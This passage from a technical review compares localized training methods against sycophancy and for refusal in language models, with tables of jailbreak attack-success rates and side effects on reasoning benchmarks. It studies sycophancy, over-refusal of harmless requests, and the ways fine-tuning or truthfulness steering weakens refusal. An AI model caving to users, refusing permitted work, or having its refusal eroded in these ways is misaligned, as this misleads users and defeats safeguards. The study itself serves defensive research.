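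Later work confirms that the signal for sycophancy is concentrated but doesn't settle where the behaviour comes from. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) used linear probes on Gemma-3, a small Google model, and found the signal in a small number of heads, mostly in the middle layers. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) reviews studies that have traced sycophancy to error-detection heads present before alignment training, to separate steering directions, and to late layers in which a user's opinion overrides the model's learned knowledge. These findings could all be correct, since a behaviour that depends on many layers can be interrupted at several points.

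### Other forms of sycophancy

Besides testing whether the model gives in when challenged, Chen and colleagues tested how often Llama-2-13B chooses answers that match the user's stated opinion, using questions about language-technology research, philosophy and politics. The original model agreed with the user 83.46% of the time. Pinpoint tuning lowered this to 81.29%, and whole-model fine-tuning lowered it to 80.73%. The researchers describe this as generalization, but these drops of two to three points are small compared with the 68-point gain in truthfulness.

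Pinpoint tuning can also have unintended effects on other behaviours. In a separate experiment, Chen and colleagues trained 64 heads selected for mathematics. The model's GSM8K score rose from 33.89% to 43.52%, but its confidence under challenge also rose, from 0.08% to 20.07%, and its truthfulness rose by about five points. The added confidence was welcome, but 20 points is a large change in a social behaviour for training aimed at arithmetic.

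### Correcting real mistakes

A model that resists pressure may also resist correction. The published scores for Llama-2-13B make it possible to work out how often the model replaced a wrong first answer with the right one after being challenged:

correction rate = (final accuracy − first-answer accuracy × truthfulness) / (1 − first-answer accuracy)

The product in the numerator is the share of all questions that the model got right both times. Subtracting it from final accuracy leaves the share that the model got wrong at first and right at the end. For the original model, the formula gives (0.303 − 0.490 × 0.189) / 0.510, or about 41%. This rate falls to about 13% after pinpoint tuning and 5% after whole-model fine-tuning. In Qwen-14B, it falls from 31% to about 13% or 14% with either method.

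Some of the original corrections were luck, because a model that abandons nearly every answer will sometimes switch to the right one. The challenge also contained no new information, so the model had to find its own mistake. Still, the correction rate fell by more than half even though the training data included conversations in which the assistant corrected itself. The paper reports the accuracy figures but not this rate.

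Later studies have directly measured how training against sycophancy can also make models less responsive to valid corrections. *Pointing to a Llama and Call it a Camel* (2025) reports that after ordinary fine-tuning against sycophancy, models that handle images accepted fewer correct suggestions as well as fewer wrong ones. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) compared how models respond to pressure alone and how they respond when the user supplies a relevant reference note. They trained four open models to keep correct answers under pressure. In three of the models, this reduced caving on all four question sets, but in nine of those twelve combinations of model and question set, it also made the model worse at updating on evidence. The worst case was Llama-3.1-8B on a fact-checking set, where caving fell by 33 points and justified updating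 fell by about 50.

Ma and colleagues also found that the heads and neurons involved in caving overlapped substantially with those involved in justified updating. They didn't test pinpoint tuning itself. But if the two behaviours share heads, a developer who located the heads behind caving perfectly would still retrain parts that the model needs for accepting good evidence. Adding examples of justified updating to the training data helped, though it didn't remove the trade-off in every case.

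The link also appears without any training. According to *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026), models that readily adopt a user's claim also tend to adopt claims from a source described as reliable. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) finds that the two tendencies no longer go together when a model can reason before replying, and recommends reporting correction rates alongside rates of caving. By that standard, pinpoint tuning only partly succeeded.

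### Safety behaviours that nobody tested

Chen and colleagues tested reasoning, mathematics, coding and general knowledge. They didn't measure whether the retrained models still refused dangerous requests, had become more biased, or were honest in situations other than having an answer challenged. The low KL divergence doesn't rule out problems in these areas, because it was measured on ordinary web text, and a model could become much more likely to help with a crime without predicting such text any differently.

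Making a model less sycophantic may not make it refuse harmful requests more often. *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (2026) tested this by injecting a feature linked to sycophancy into a model's activations during fine-tuning and then removing it. The study tested the same versions of the model on 400 sycophancy prompts and 296 clearly harmful requests. Sycophancy rose or fell substantially depending on the sign of the injection, but refusal didn't consistently change with it. The method isn't pinpoint tuning, so the result may not carry over, but the same two tests would have been easy to run on the retrained Llama-2 models.

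### Later reruns

Two groups repeated pinpoint tuning in 2026, both on small open models. It is unclear how much their results matter for larger systems, because models differ widely in how easily they give in to pushback. In *Sycophancy under Pressure* (2025), by Zhang, Jia and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B gave up 92% of its correct answers to school science questions when users pushed a specific wrong answer, while OpenAI's o3 gave up 0.3%.

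O'Brien, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Bad Neurons*, used pinpoint tuning as a baseline for their own method, which retrains neurons instead of heads. They trained the top 48 heads in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. This had little effect on how often the models agreed with the user on the three sets of opinion questions that Chen and colleagues had used. The larger model's rate of agreement went from 98.59% to 98.69%, from 74.20% to 73.95%, and from 98.71% to 99.34%, and the smaller model's largest change was a drop of 1.45 points. Neither model's scores changed on a set of open-ended prompts. The larger model did improve on all four parts of Syco-Bench, which tests, for example, whether a model sides with the user against a friend.

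The rerun is closer to a repeat of the earlier result than to a failed replication. None of its tests challenges a correct answer, which is the situation the training addresses, and Chen and colleagues had also found almost no change on the opinion questions. The training may also have been weaker because O'Brien and colleagues trained Gemma on conversations generated with a Llama model. They published no scores for general ability, so the rerun provides no evidence about side effects outside sycophancy.

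Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, offer a more informative comparison. They asked SmolLM3-3B, a three-billion-parameter model, true-or-false questions, each with and without a user's opinion attached, and counted how often the opinion changed the answer. For pinpoint tuning, they ranked the model's 576 attention heads by path patching and trained 32 of them with LoRA. They also trained LoRA adapters on all the heads using the same 1,600 examples.

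The paper's own method used reinforcement learning without being given any correct answers. It sampled 64 responses to each question, each with a guess about how people would answer, and rewarded answers that were more common among the responses than the guesses implied. This took about 80 times as much computation as the other two methods.

Every model answered the test questions under two prompts. The plain prompt asked only for an answer, and the pinpoint and all-heads versions were trained only on this format. The prediction prompt also asked what percentage of people would answer "true". Before training, attaching an opinion to the question changed between 23% and 27% of answers. The accuracy columns show the change, in percentage points, on questions with no opinion attached.

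| Method | Answers changed, plain prompt | Answers changed, prediction prompt | Accuracy, plain prompt | Accuracy, prediction prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pinpoint tuning | 3% | 19% | +2 | −15 |
| LoRA on all heads | 1% | 2% | +1 | +6 |
| Reinforcement learning | 4% | 7% | −2 | 0 |

Pinpoint tuning appeared to work very well with the plain prompt, but most of the benefit disappeared with the prediction prompt. Under that prompt, the model was also 15 points less accurate than before training when no opinion was given, and 12 points less accurate when one was. The scoring program could read all 100 answers in each condition, so formatting errors don't explain the loss. Mytsyk and colleagues attribute the loss to training only 32 heads on a single format. The format alone can't be the cause, since LoRA on all heads used the same format and improved the results under both prompts.

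Here pinpoint tuning had the larger side effect, the reverse of the pattern in Llama-2. This evidence is weak, though, because each method was trained once and tested on 100 questions, and pinpoint tuning used twice the learning rate of the all-heads version. Neither method was tested for general ability beyond accuracy on these questions.

The ranking of heads was not obviously at fault. Mytsyk and colleagues ran the control that was missing in 2024, knocking out either the chosen heads or 32 random ones by setting them to zero. The model's lean towards the sycophantic answer was 0.43 without the chosen heads and 0.59 without the random ones. They give no figure for the intact model, so the size of either effect is unknown, but the chosen heads clearly mattered more for sycophancy. Retraining those heads still made the model worse at answering plain questions in a format it hadn't been trained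 on, and the knockout results did not predict this.

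## Retraining selected neurons

A neuron is much smaller than an attention head, so retraining a few neurons might change a behaviour more precisely than pinpoint tuning of heads. O'Brien and colleagues tried this to reduce sycophancy, and other groups have tried it to make models refuse harmful requests. The retraining usually changed the intended behaviour a great deal. However, the researchers tested for few side effects, and the training against sycophancy made both tested models more sycophantic about politics.

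### Choosing weights linked to sycophancy

O'Brien and colleagues used Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, for which ready-made sparse autoencoders exist. They ran about 1,200 sycophantic and non-sycophantic examples through each model and recorded every feature's highest and average activation. They then trained a linear probe to distinguish the two kinds of example, using features from nine layers of the smaller model and eleven of the larger one.

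The probe gives each feature a weight, and a large weight marks a feature that helps to predict sycophancy. Each feature also has a direction, which is the vector it contributes when the autoencoder rebuilds the activations. To get from features back to the model's own weights, O'Brien and colleagues added up the directions in each layer:

s = Σ wⱼdⱼ

Here wⱼ is the probe's weight for feature j and dⱼ is the feature's direction. The result s has one score for each dimension of the MLP's input. They kept the dimensions with the largest scores, positive or negative, until these made up 20% of the total across the chosen layers. That came to 3.2% of the dimensions in the 2B model and 2.8% in the 9B model.

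The paper calls these dimensions neurons, but they aren't neurons in the usual sense. For each chosen dimension, the mask let training change the weights through which the layer's neurons read from and write to that dimension. Every neuron in a chosen layer could therefore change slightly, so the intervention is less localized than the paper's description, "3% of MLP neurons", suggests.

In the training examples, a user pushes a false belief and the answer stays truthful. In one, the user says that an expert panel has identified the artists of Die Brücke as Impressionists, although they were Expressionists. The training loss also penalized KL divergence from the original model to limit side effects.

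It is unclear how accurately the probe identified sycophancy, because the paper reports 93–100% accuracy in one place and about 80% in another. A simpler probe, trained on raw activations instead of features, selected different weights, and retraining those worked better on several tests in the 9B model.

### Less sycophancy on two topics, more on a third

The table shows how often, in per cent, each model sided with the user on Chen and colleagues' three sets of opinion questions.

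| Questions about | 2B, before | 2B, after | 9B, before | 9B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language-technology research | 91.26 | 50.00 | 98.59 | 83.36 |
| Philosophy | 90.35 | 50.15 | 98.71 | 60.81 |
| Politics | 50.22 | 79.60 | 74.20 | 86.13 |

The paper's text lists politics among the improvements, but its tables show that agreement with the user on politics rose in both models. Averaging over the three sets would hide this rise, because mean agreement fell from 77.3% to 59.9% in the 2B model and from 90.5% to 76.8% in the 9B model.

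The scores near 50% are hard to interpret. Each question offers two answers, so if users on either side of an issue are equally common, a model that keeps to its own view regardless of theirs will agree with them half the time. That would mean the training had worked. But a model that had stopped answering the question would also score about 50% if it picked at random, or if it always picked the first answer and the order was balanced.

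To tell these apart, a researcher could ask the same question on behalf of users with opposite opinions. A model with its own view would give both users the same answer, but a model that was guessing often wouldn't. Swapping the order of the answers would reveal whether a model always picks the answer in the same position. O'Brien and colleagues report neither check.

The 2B model began to side with the user on politics four times out of five, which rules out the simplest version of either explanation. Its politics score would have stayed near 50% if it had learned to ignore users altogether or had started guessing at everything, so what it learned must have depended on the topic.

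The choice of weights probably didn't cause the rise in agreement on politics. When O'Brien and colleagues retrained the weights picked out by the simpler probe, agreement rose even further, to 86.41% in the 2B model and 92.18% in the 9B model. The training examples are a more likely cause, since they taught the models to defend facts, and a political question often has no correct answer to defend. Training the whole model on the same examples would help to settle this, but the paper doesn't include that comparison, so it can't show whether localized training had smaller side effects than whole-model training would.

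Agreement can improve elsewhere without rising on politics. One of the paper's baselines, fine-tuning on a different set of artificial examples, lowered the 2B model's agreement on language technology to 49.25% and left its agreement on politics at 49.14%. But the same baseline had almost no effect on any of the three sets in the 9B model.

Results on other measures of sycophancy were also mixed. On Syco-Bench, the models shifted their positions less to mirror the user's, with scores falling from 4.39 to 2.68 in the 2B model and from 4.25 to 1.80 in the 9B model. But both models became more willing to go along with delusional statements, with scores rising from 2.90 to 3.30 in the 2B model and from 3.00 to 3.43 in the 9B model. For a vulnerable user, the second change could matter more than the first.

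Some unevenness across kinds of sycophancy was to be expected, since pinpoint tuning had already made models less likely to cave when challenged but had little effect on whether they agreed with users' stated opinions. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) lists other kinds, such as biased feedback and repeating a user's mistakes. The politics result is more surprising because only the topic changed, not the kind of sycophancy or the form of the question. Someone who tested the retrained model only on philosophy would have predicted the wrong direction of change for politics.

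O'Brien and colleagues report no tests of mathematics, coding, general knowledge or refusal. They warn that it is easy to overtrain when training just a few neurons, and that this can make a model lose earlier abilities as it learns something new (catastrophic forgetting), but they did not check whether this had happened in their experiments.

### Neurons that affect several safety behaviours

Sycophancy and compliance with harmful requests may partly depend on the same neurons. In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for neurons that predict hallucination, meaning false answers that sound plausible. They trained a classifier to distinguish a model's true answers to trivia questions from its false ones, and kept the neurons that the classifier counted as evidence of a false answer. In each of six models, the classifier used at most 35 of every 100,000 neurons.

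Gao and colleagues then multiplied these neurons' activations by a factor between 0 and 3, without retraining anything. Turning the neurons up generally made the models more likely to accept false premises, follow misleading text, give up correct answers when challenged, and help with harmful requests. Turning them down generally made all four less likely. They conclude that the neurons carry a general tendency to comply, and that hallucination is one result of it.

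Here, turning the neurons down had welcome side effects. But the link also means that any training that strengthened these neurons, for whatever purpose, could make a model easier to misuse. The size of the effect would be hard to predict, because in some models acceptance of false premises or harmful requests dropped at intermediate settings, against the overall trend.

### SN-Tune

SN-Tune strengthens refusal by retraining what its developers call safety neurons. In Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron*, a neuron is any single row or column of a weight matrix, in attention as well as in the MLP. Its importance for a query is how far the layer's output moves without it:

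importance = ‖h(without the neuron) − h‖

A safety neuron is one whose importance passes a threshold for every query in a set of harmful queries. With 200 queries, 2,329 neurons in Llama-3-8B-Instruct met this criterion. The paper gives their share of the model as about 0.5% in some places and 0.1% in another.

The search doesn't compare harmful queries with harmless ones, so it can also select neurons that matter for reading any sentence. An ablation test by Zhao and colleagues is somewhat reassuring. Switching off the safety neurons in Llama-2-7B-Chat raised its average rate of harmful responses from 4.2% to 87.2%, but its average score on MMLU and GSM8K fell only from 36.5% to 34.8%. That is close to the 35.6% they measured after switching off the same number of random neurons.

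They retrained the selected neurons with a single pass over 50 examples in which a model refuses a harmful question. They measured harm as the average success rate of direct requests and three kinds of jailbreak (prompts designed to get round refusals). This average fell from 65.5% to 2.0% in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, from 70.8% to 4.5% in Mistral-7B-Instruct, and from 93.5% to 3.0% in Vicuna-13B. They checked for side effects by testing all three models on MMLU, GSM8K and ARC-Challenge (a set of school science questions). All nine scores rose by 0.4 to 6.4 points.

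These results depended on stopping early. When Zhao and colleagues trained the safety neurons of the base version of Llama-2-7B for ten passes, the harm score reached a perfect 0.0, but the general score also fell to 0.0, from 29.8 before training. Even three passes at a tenth of the usual learning rate left a general score of only 6.8. A ruined model gives no harmful answers, so a developer who looked only at the harm score would have chosen the ten-pass model. Zhao and colleagues say the model kept its general ability after one pass because so few neurons were trained, but the ten-pass run trained no more neurons than that.

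Some of the safety neurons also help the model process ordinary text. Zhao and colleagues identified these by running the same search on Wikipedia articles. They suspected that this overlap explains why harmless training can weaken refusal, and tested the idea by fine-tuning models on school mathematics. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, this raised the harm score from 0% to 41%. When all the safety neurons were strengthened beforehand, the score rose to 38%. When only those not used for ordinary text were strengthened, it rose to 26%, with nearly the same gain in mathematics. In Mistral-7B-Instruct, the corresponding scores after fine-tuning were 79%, 72% and 41%. This is modest evidence that side effects can be anticipated, since knowing which neurons had two uses helped the researchers reduce the weakening of refusal.

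Refusal may also vary by language, much as sycophancy varied by topic. Zhao and colleagues searched for safety neurons in English, Italian, Chinese, Thai and Vietnamese, and found that the sets for different languages typically overlapped by less than 30%. Training on English refusals might therefore do little for requests in Thai. Zhao and colleagues didn't test the retrained models in other languages, or check whether the models had begun to refuse harmless requests. The second omission is serious because all 50 training examples were refusals.

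### NeST

In *NeST*, Behrouzi, Wu and colleagues (2026) chose neurons by comparing harmful prompts with harmless ones. They recorded each MLP neuron's strongest activation on both sets of prompts and trained a linear probe in every layer to tell the sets apart. They kept neurons whose probe weight was more than three standard deviations above the layer's average, which works out to roughly 700 neurons in Llama-3.2-1B. They then grouped neurons with similar activations and trained one shared update per group, so they trained only 400,000 parameters per model on average.

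Half of the 20,000 training examples paired a harmful request with a refusal, and the other half paired a harmless question with a helpful answer. Retraining only the selected neurons lowered the average success rate of 1,000 jailbreak prompts across ten models from 44.5% to 1.1%. Whole-model fine-tuning on the same examples lowered it to 1.0%, and LoRA lowered it to 7.6%.

Behrouzi and colleagues also ran SN-Tune on these models, and jailbreaks then succeeded 50.4% of the time, more often than before the retraining. When they used a different model to judge the same kind of test, SN-Tune lowered the rate from 17.0% to 11.2%. How much SN-Tune appears to help therefore depends heavily on the jailbreaks and the judge, while NeST did well with both judges.

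After NeST, average scores fell from 61.2% to 60.3% on GSM8K, from 60.9% to 57.2% on MMLU and from 74.0% to 69.1% on ARC. The paper calls these changes minor, but the loss on ARC is twice the largest benchmark loss that pinpoint tuning caused in Llama-2-13B. The paper shows that training selected neurons can match whole-model training on refusal, but it doesn't show that NeST does less damage, because it gives no such scores for the models trained with whole-model fine-tuning or LoRA.

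Behrouzi and colleagues measured over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. On average, the retrained models refused 0.9% of 500 harmless questions, and no model refused more than 1.6%. This result is weaker than it looks because the questions came from Natural Reasoning, which also supplied the harmless half of the training data. They also don't report how many questions the models refused before training. Few people would expect a model to refuse an academic reasoning question anyway. A harder test, such as XSTest, would use harmless requests that sound dangerous, like how to kill a computer process.

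The harmless prompts used to choose the neurons also came from Natural Reasoning, so the probe may partly be detecting style or subject rather than harm. Behrouzi and colleagues tried a different source of harmful prompts and found mostly the same neurons, with an average overlap of 90.2%, but they kept the harmless prompts the same. If the chosen neurons respond to anything that doesn't resemble an exam question, the retrained model could refuse too many everyday requests, and an over-refusal test made of exam-like questions would not reveal this.

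NeST can also restore refusal in models that other developers have fine-tuned for particular jobs, using the neurons identified in the original model. Across ten such models, including ones for medical consultation and financial reasoning, the jailbreak success rate fell from 53.8% to 0.8%. The paper doesn't report whether the models remained as good at medicine or finance.

### What "capability preserved" covers

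The evidence that SN-Tune and NeST preserve a model's abilities comes mainly from MMLU, GSM8K and ARC. These benchmarks test knowledge and reasoning on questions with one correct answer. They don't measure how well a model writes longer text, gives advice, or handles requests near the boundary of what it should refuse. Yet *NeuronTune* (Pan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) lists frequent refusal of harmless queries and poorer text as common failings of current safety methods, along with weaker performance on general tasks.

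Behrouzi and colleagues argue that the three benchmarks would also reveal over-refusal, because a refusal counts as a wrong answer. That would work if models refused indiscriminately, but a model can answer every arithmetic problem and still refuse a nurse's question about overdoses. Because refusals count as wrong answers, some of the five-point loss on ARC could also be refusals, and the published averages don't separate refusals from mistakes.

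Some evidence suggests that reasoning benchmarks are a poor way to detect the unwanted side effects of safety training. In *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained versions of Llama-2-7B to prefer harmless answers, helpful answers, or good reasoning, among other aims. They ranked MLP neurons by how much each kind of training changed their activations. The rankings for harmlessness and helpfulness were very similar, but the ranking for reasoning was much less similar to either.

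They then took about 15,000 neurons that ranked highly for both harmlessness and helpfulness, and copied their activations from one trained model into the other while the other generated text. Copying from the helpful model into the harmless one raised the harmless model's helpfulness score by 9.3 points and its harm score by 9.7. Copying in the opposite direction lowered the helpful model's harm score by 12.9 points and its helpfulness score by 3.5. Mistral and Gemma models showed the same trade-off.

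If refusal training acts on shared neurons like these, it is more likely to reduce helpfulness than to worsen arithmetic. Researchers have not yet tested this prediction on SN-Tune or NeST, and it may not hold for both, because the methods select different neurons. Chen, Wang and colleagues searched only MLPs, as did Behrouzi and colleagues, but Zhao and colleagues found 77% of the safety neurons in Llama-2-7B-Chat in its attention layers.

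## Attention heads that serve both truthfulness and refusal

Truthfulness and refusal may also share attention heads. In *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment*, Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2025) found that making a model more truthful could make it far more willing to answer harmful requests. They attribute this to heads that contribute to both behaviours, but their experiments don't establish that the shared heads cause it. A related method, Conflict-Aware Sparse Tuning, scores heads before training and doesn't train the ones most likely to cause damage.

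### More truthful answers, weaker refusal

Mahmoud and colleagues first tested two existing methods for reducing hallucination. Inference-time intervention shifts the outputs of attention heads associated with true answers, and TruthX moves activations along a learned "truthful" direction. Both methods made Llama-3-8B-Instruct more accurate on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. They also raised its attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that get an unsafe reply, on two sets of such requests, AdvBench and StrongReject. With inference-time intervention, Llama-2-Chat models of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters gave unsafe replies to 26%, 9% and 21% of AdvBench requests, but the paper gives no figures for the unmodified models.

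To study the effect more closely, the researchers built their own steering direction by training a rank-one LoRA adapter on TruthfulQA questions paired with wrong answers. This adapter can add only multiples of a single vector to a layer's output, so the training produced a direction for hallucination. A negative strength α steers the model towards truthful answers. All results are percentages.

| α | TruthfulQA accuracy | AdvBench attack success | StrongReject attack success |
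|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.7 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 0 (no steering) | 14.4 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| −1 | 13.8 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| −2 | 15.6 | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| −3 | 20.2 | 27.9 | 40.9 |
| −4 | 23.0 | 68.7 | 61.3 |
| −5 | 26.1 | 74.8 | 66.5 |

Gentle steering had little effect, good or bad. When the steering setting went from −2 to −3, accuracy rose by less than five points, while attack success on StrongReject rose by 38 points. A developer who tested only the first two settings would have badly underestimated the side effect at the third.

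The stronger settings may have damaged the model more generally. Some steered replies begin with garbled phrases such as "I'm't excited to talk about a virus", and Mahmoud and colleagues don't report how well the steered model handled ordinary tasks. They also don't report steering along a random direction at the same strength, which might have weakened refusal too. Steering also may not have made the model more truthful outside the test. The paper's example of a truthful reply lists six crime rates, four of which contain the digits 444, so some may be invented.

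### Scoring the heads

To find the heads responsible, Mahmoud and colleagues switched off one head at a time and recorded how much less likely each of two answers became:

influence on an answer = log P(answer) − log P(answer, head off)

contrastive influence = influence on wrong answer − influence on right answer

Suppose switching off a head lowers the log-probability of the wrong answer by 0.5 and that of the right answer by 0.2. The head's contrastive influence is the difference, 0.3. Because this is positive, the head counts as a hallucination head. A negative score would mean the head raises the log-probability of the right answer relative to the wrong one.

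They averaged over 800 TruthfulQA examples and found hallucination heads mostly in the middle and later layers. Steering towards truth reduced the influence of these heads and increased that of heads favouring correct answers. They then scored heads for refusal in the same way, with a refusal and a harmful reply as the two answers. Steering towards truth also reduced the influence of the refusal heads. In the unsteered model, the hallucination and refusal heads had what the paper calls a "notable overlap".

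The paper shows the overlap but doesn't report its size. Llama-3-8B has 1,024 heads, so if each list contained 200 of them, about 39 would appear on both by chance. The refusal heads were identified using 157 StrongReject requests that the steered model had already answered, so heads weakened by steering were more likely to score highly. In both tests, the model chose between options A and B, and the heads that matter for picking a letter may differ from those that matter when a model writes its own reply.

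### Does the overlap explain the loss?

Mahmoud and colleagues patched out the top 20 overlapping heads in the unsteered model, and attack success rose significantly. This supports the claim that those heads contribute to refusal, but the evidence would be stronger with a comparison to 20 random heads, which they don't report. *When Thinking Backfires* (2025) includes that control for a different set of refusal heads, chosen because they attend to an empty reasoning section before the reply. Removing them weakened refusal more than removing random heads did. However, most of the influential heads were in the lower layers, and the experiment didn't involve truthfulness.

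Even with a random control, ablation wouldn't show whether steering weakens refusal through the shared heads. A direct test, which Mahmoud and colleagues didn't run, would steer the model towards truth while holding those heads at their original outputs. If refusal returned, the overlap would explain the loss; otherwise the cause would have to be elsewhere, perhaps in later layers that receive the altered residual stream.

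We also can't predict from overlap alone whether a side effect will be harmful or helpful, because two behaviours can use the same head but depend on different directions in its output. Other studies have found helpful side effects. When Gao and colleagues turned down neurons linked to hallucination, their models generally became less likely to comply with harmful requests. *From Hallucinations to Jailbreaks* (2025), a study of vision-language models that inspired Mahmoud and colleagues, also reports that making a model more robust to either hallucinations or jailbreaks can make it more robust to the other.

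Part of the disagreement may come from what each study counts as hallucination. *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) separates repeating a common misconception from fabricating a fact, and TruthfulQA mainly tests for repeated misconceptions. Gao and colleagues used trivia questions. The selected components can also differ between question-answering datasets. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) re-tested Gao's method and confirmed that the selected neurons predict and affect hallucination, but no neuron was selected on all three datasets. It concludes that each selection is a sample from a larger group of correlated neurons. If the same is true of heads, a list made with TruthfulQA could miss much of the overlap with refusal or exaggerate it.

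### Protecting refusal during fine-tuning

Mahmoud and colleagues argue that the same overlap explains why harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusal. Their remedy leaves the shared heads trainable but blocks changes along directions tied to refusal. They trained a sparse autoencoder on attention outputs, used about 200 harmful prompts to pick out features associated with refusal, and discarded any that were also associated with hallucination. At each training step, they removed the part of the update g that lay in the space spanned by the remaining features:

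g′ = g − (projection of g onto the refusal space)

They tested this by fine-tuning Llama-3-8B-Instruct on common-sense questions, in one case mixing in 10% harmful instructions with harmful replies. Accuracy in the table is averaged over seven reasoning and language tasks, and the dash marks a figure the paper doesn't give. All values are percentages.

| Training data | Method | Accuracy | AdvBench attack success | StrongReject attack success |
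|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original model | 67.15 | 0.77 | 0.32 |
| Harmless | Ordinary LoRA | 76.37 | 2.88 | 0.96 |
| Harmless | Refusal features protected | 75.09 | 0.58 | 0.00 |
| 10% harmful | Ordinary LoRA | 75.41 | 55.19 | 57.51 |
| 10% harmful | Random features protected | – | 40.00 | 23.00 |
| 10% harmful | Refusal features protected | 73.59 | 4.04 | 1.92 |

With harmless data, ordinary LoRA weakened refusal only slightly, producing about a dozen more unsafe replies than the protected version across 500 AdvBench requests. The paper's reported 19-point gain in accuracy comes from a misprinted average for another baseline, and the actual gain over that baseline is about six points. The method is one or two points less accurate than ordinary LoRA.

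The results with harmful data are much stronger. Protecting random features helped somewhat, but protecting the refusal features helped far more. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the method cut attack success on StrongReject from 30.03% to 3.51%. SAP, a rival method that doesn't use a sparse autoencoder, did nearly as well, with 5.75% attack success and the same average accuracy.

Mahmoud and colleagues didn't apply the fix to inference-time intervention, TruthX or their own steering direction, so it hasn't been shown to solve the problem that motivated it. The nearest evidence is that after fine-tuning on harmless data with refusal protected, Llama-3's score on one TruthfulQA measure rose slightly, from 34.8 to 36.5, while attack success stayed close to zero.

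### Choosing heads to leave alone

Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global*, take a simpler approach to protecting other abilities, which is to freeze the risky heads altogether. Their method, Conflict-Aware Sparse Tuning, uses two small sets of examples, 500 MMLU questions and 500 harmful prompts. For each head h, it computes the gradient for each set, meaning the direction in which changing the head's weights alters the training loss fastest. The conflict between the two gradients is

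O(h) = (1 − cos(g_safety, g_utility)) / 2

which is 0 when they point the same way and 1 when they are opposite. The method then masks the head and measures how far accuracy on MMLU and the refusal rate move. It converts these into percentile ranks among all the heads, G(h) for general ability and R(h) for refusal, and combines everything in one score:

S(h) = exp(G(h) − R(h))

C(h) = O(h) × S(h)

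If a head's two gradients are at right angles, O is 0.5. If the head also ranks at 0.9 for general ability and 0.1 for refusal, C is 0.5 × e^0.8, or about 1.1. A head with these ranks reversed has a C of about 0.22 and is better to train, because it matters more to refusal and less to general ability.

Cai and colleagues divided the heads of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Mistral-7B into four equal groups by score and trained each group separately with LoRA on 10,000 prompts, half of them harmful. They trained only the query matrices, which help determine where a head attends. They also kept the MLPs and the other attention weights frozen when training all heads, which they call "full" fine-tuning. The table shows how many points each version lost, averaged over MMLU, GSM8K, and tests of common sense and harder mathematics.

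| Heads trained | Llama | Qwen | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter with highest conflict | 10.1 | 22.1 | 16.2 |
| Second quarter | 8.8 | 23.9 | 7.7 |
| Third quarter | 7.4 | 23.0 | 4.3 |
| Quarter with lowest conflict | 4.8 | 3.6 | 2.9 |
| Random quarter | 8.3 | 6.4 | 4.6 |
| All heads | 29.3 | 27.0 | 9.4 |

Training the lowest-conflict quarter of the heads did the least damage in every model. In Llama it also improved safety as much as training all the heads, raising the average share of harmful prompts the model resisted from 67.2% to 92.6%. In the other two models it improved safety less than training all the heads did. Qwen reached 81.5% instead of 88.7%, and Mistral reached 65.1% instead of 73.0%.

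Cai and colleagues conclude that most of the lost ability comes from updating a small group of high-conflict heads. This fits their Mistral results well, but not those for Llama or Qwen. In Llama, the highest-conflict quarter of heads accounts for only about a third of the four groups' combined losses. In Qwen, training any of three quarters did almost as much damage as training every head, and only the remaining quarter was relatively safe to train. Yet Qwen lost only 6.4 points when a random quarter was trained, which would normally include heads from all four groups. This is hard to explain if particular heads are responsible for the damage, and suggests that the damage depends partly on which heads change together.

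Much of the benefit also came from training fewer heads, regardless of which ones. In Llama, training a random quarter of the heads instead of all of them reduced the loss of general ability by 21 points, and choosing the lowest-conflict quarter reduced it by another 3.5. Changing the training method to PCGrad, which removes the part of each safety update that conflicts with the gradient for general ability, helped as well. When Cai and colleagues applied it to all the heads, the loss fell from 29.3 points to 6.4 in Llama and from 27.0 to 2.8 in Qwen, but it also lowered both models' safety scores somewhat. With PCGrad, choosing the lowest-conflict heads made almost no difference to Qwen's general ability, and in Mistral it gave a lower average than training all the heads.

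A model may keep its knowledge even when its benchmark scores fall. When all heads were trained, Qwen's GSM8K score fell from 91.0% to 24.2%, while its MMLU score fell by less than a point. In the examples Cai and colleagues give, the damaged models skip the working and jump to an answer, or refuse a harmless question about a babysitter's wages. This is still bad for users, but developers might find a lost habit easier to restore than lost knowledge.

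Pinpoint tuning selects the heads that drive the intended behaviour, while Cai and colleagues' Conflict-Aware Sparse Tuning mainly selects heads that can be retrained while sparing other abilities. Their results suggest that sparing other abilities can matter more when choosing heads, since retraining any of the four groups of heads in Llama made the model resist harmful prompts about equally well, with safety scores between 91% and 95%. As with fact editing, the training didn't have to target the source of the behaviour. The same scoring could help with truthfulness if researchers measured the conflict between truthfulness and refusal and froze the heads where it was worst, but neither group tried this.

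### How well the scores predicted side effects

Mahmoud and colleagues measured the loss of refusal first and looked for shared heads afterwards, partly with prompts on which refusal had already failed, so they didn't use overlap to forecast the loss. Their measure of overlap also comes from the unsteered model, so by itself it can't predict the sudden rise in attack success between steering strengths of −2 and −3.

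Cai and colleagues did compute their scores before training, which makes theirs the better test of predictability. For each group of heads, they compared the average conflict score with the ability lost per point of safety gained:

cost = max(0, (ability before − ability after) / (safety after − safety before))

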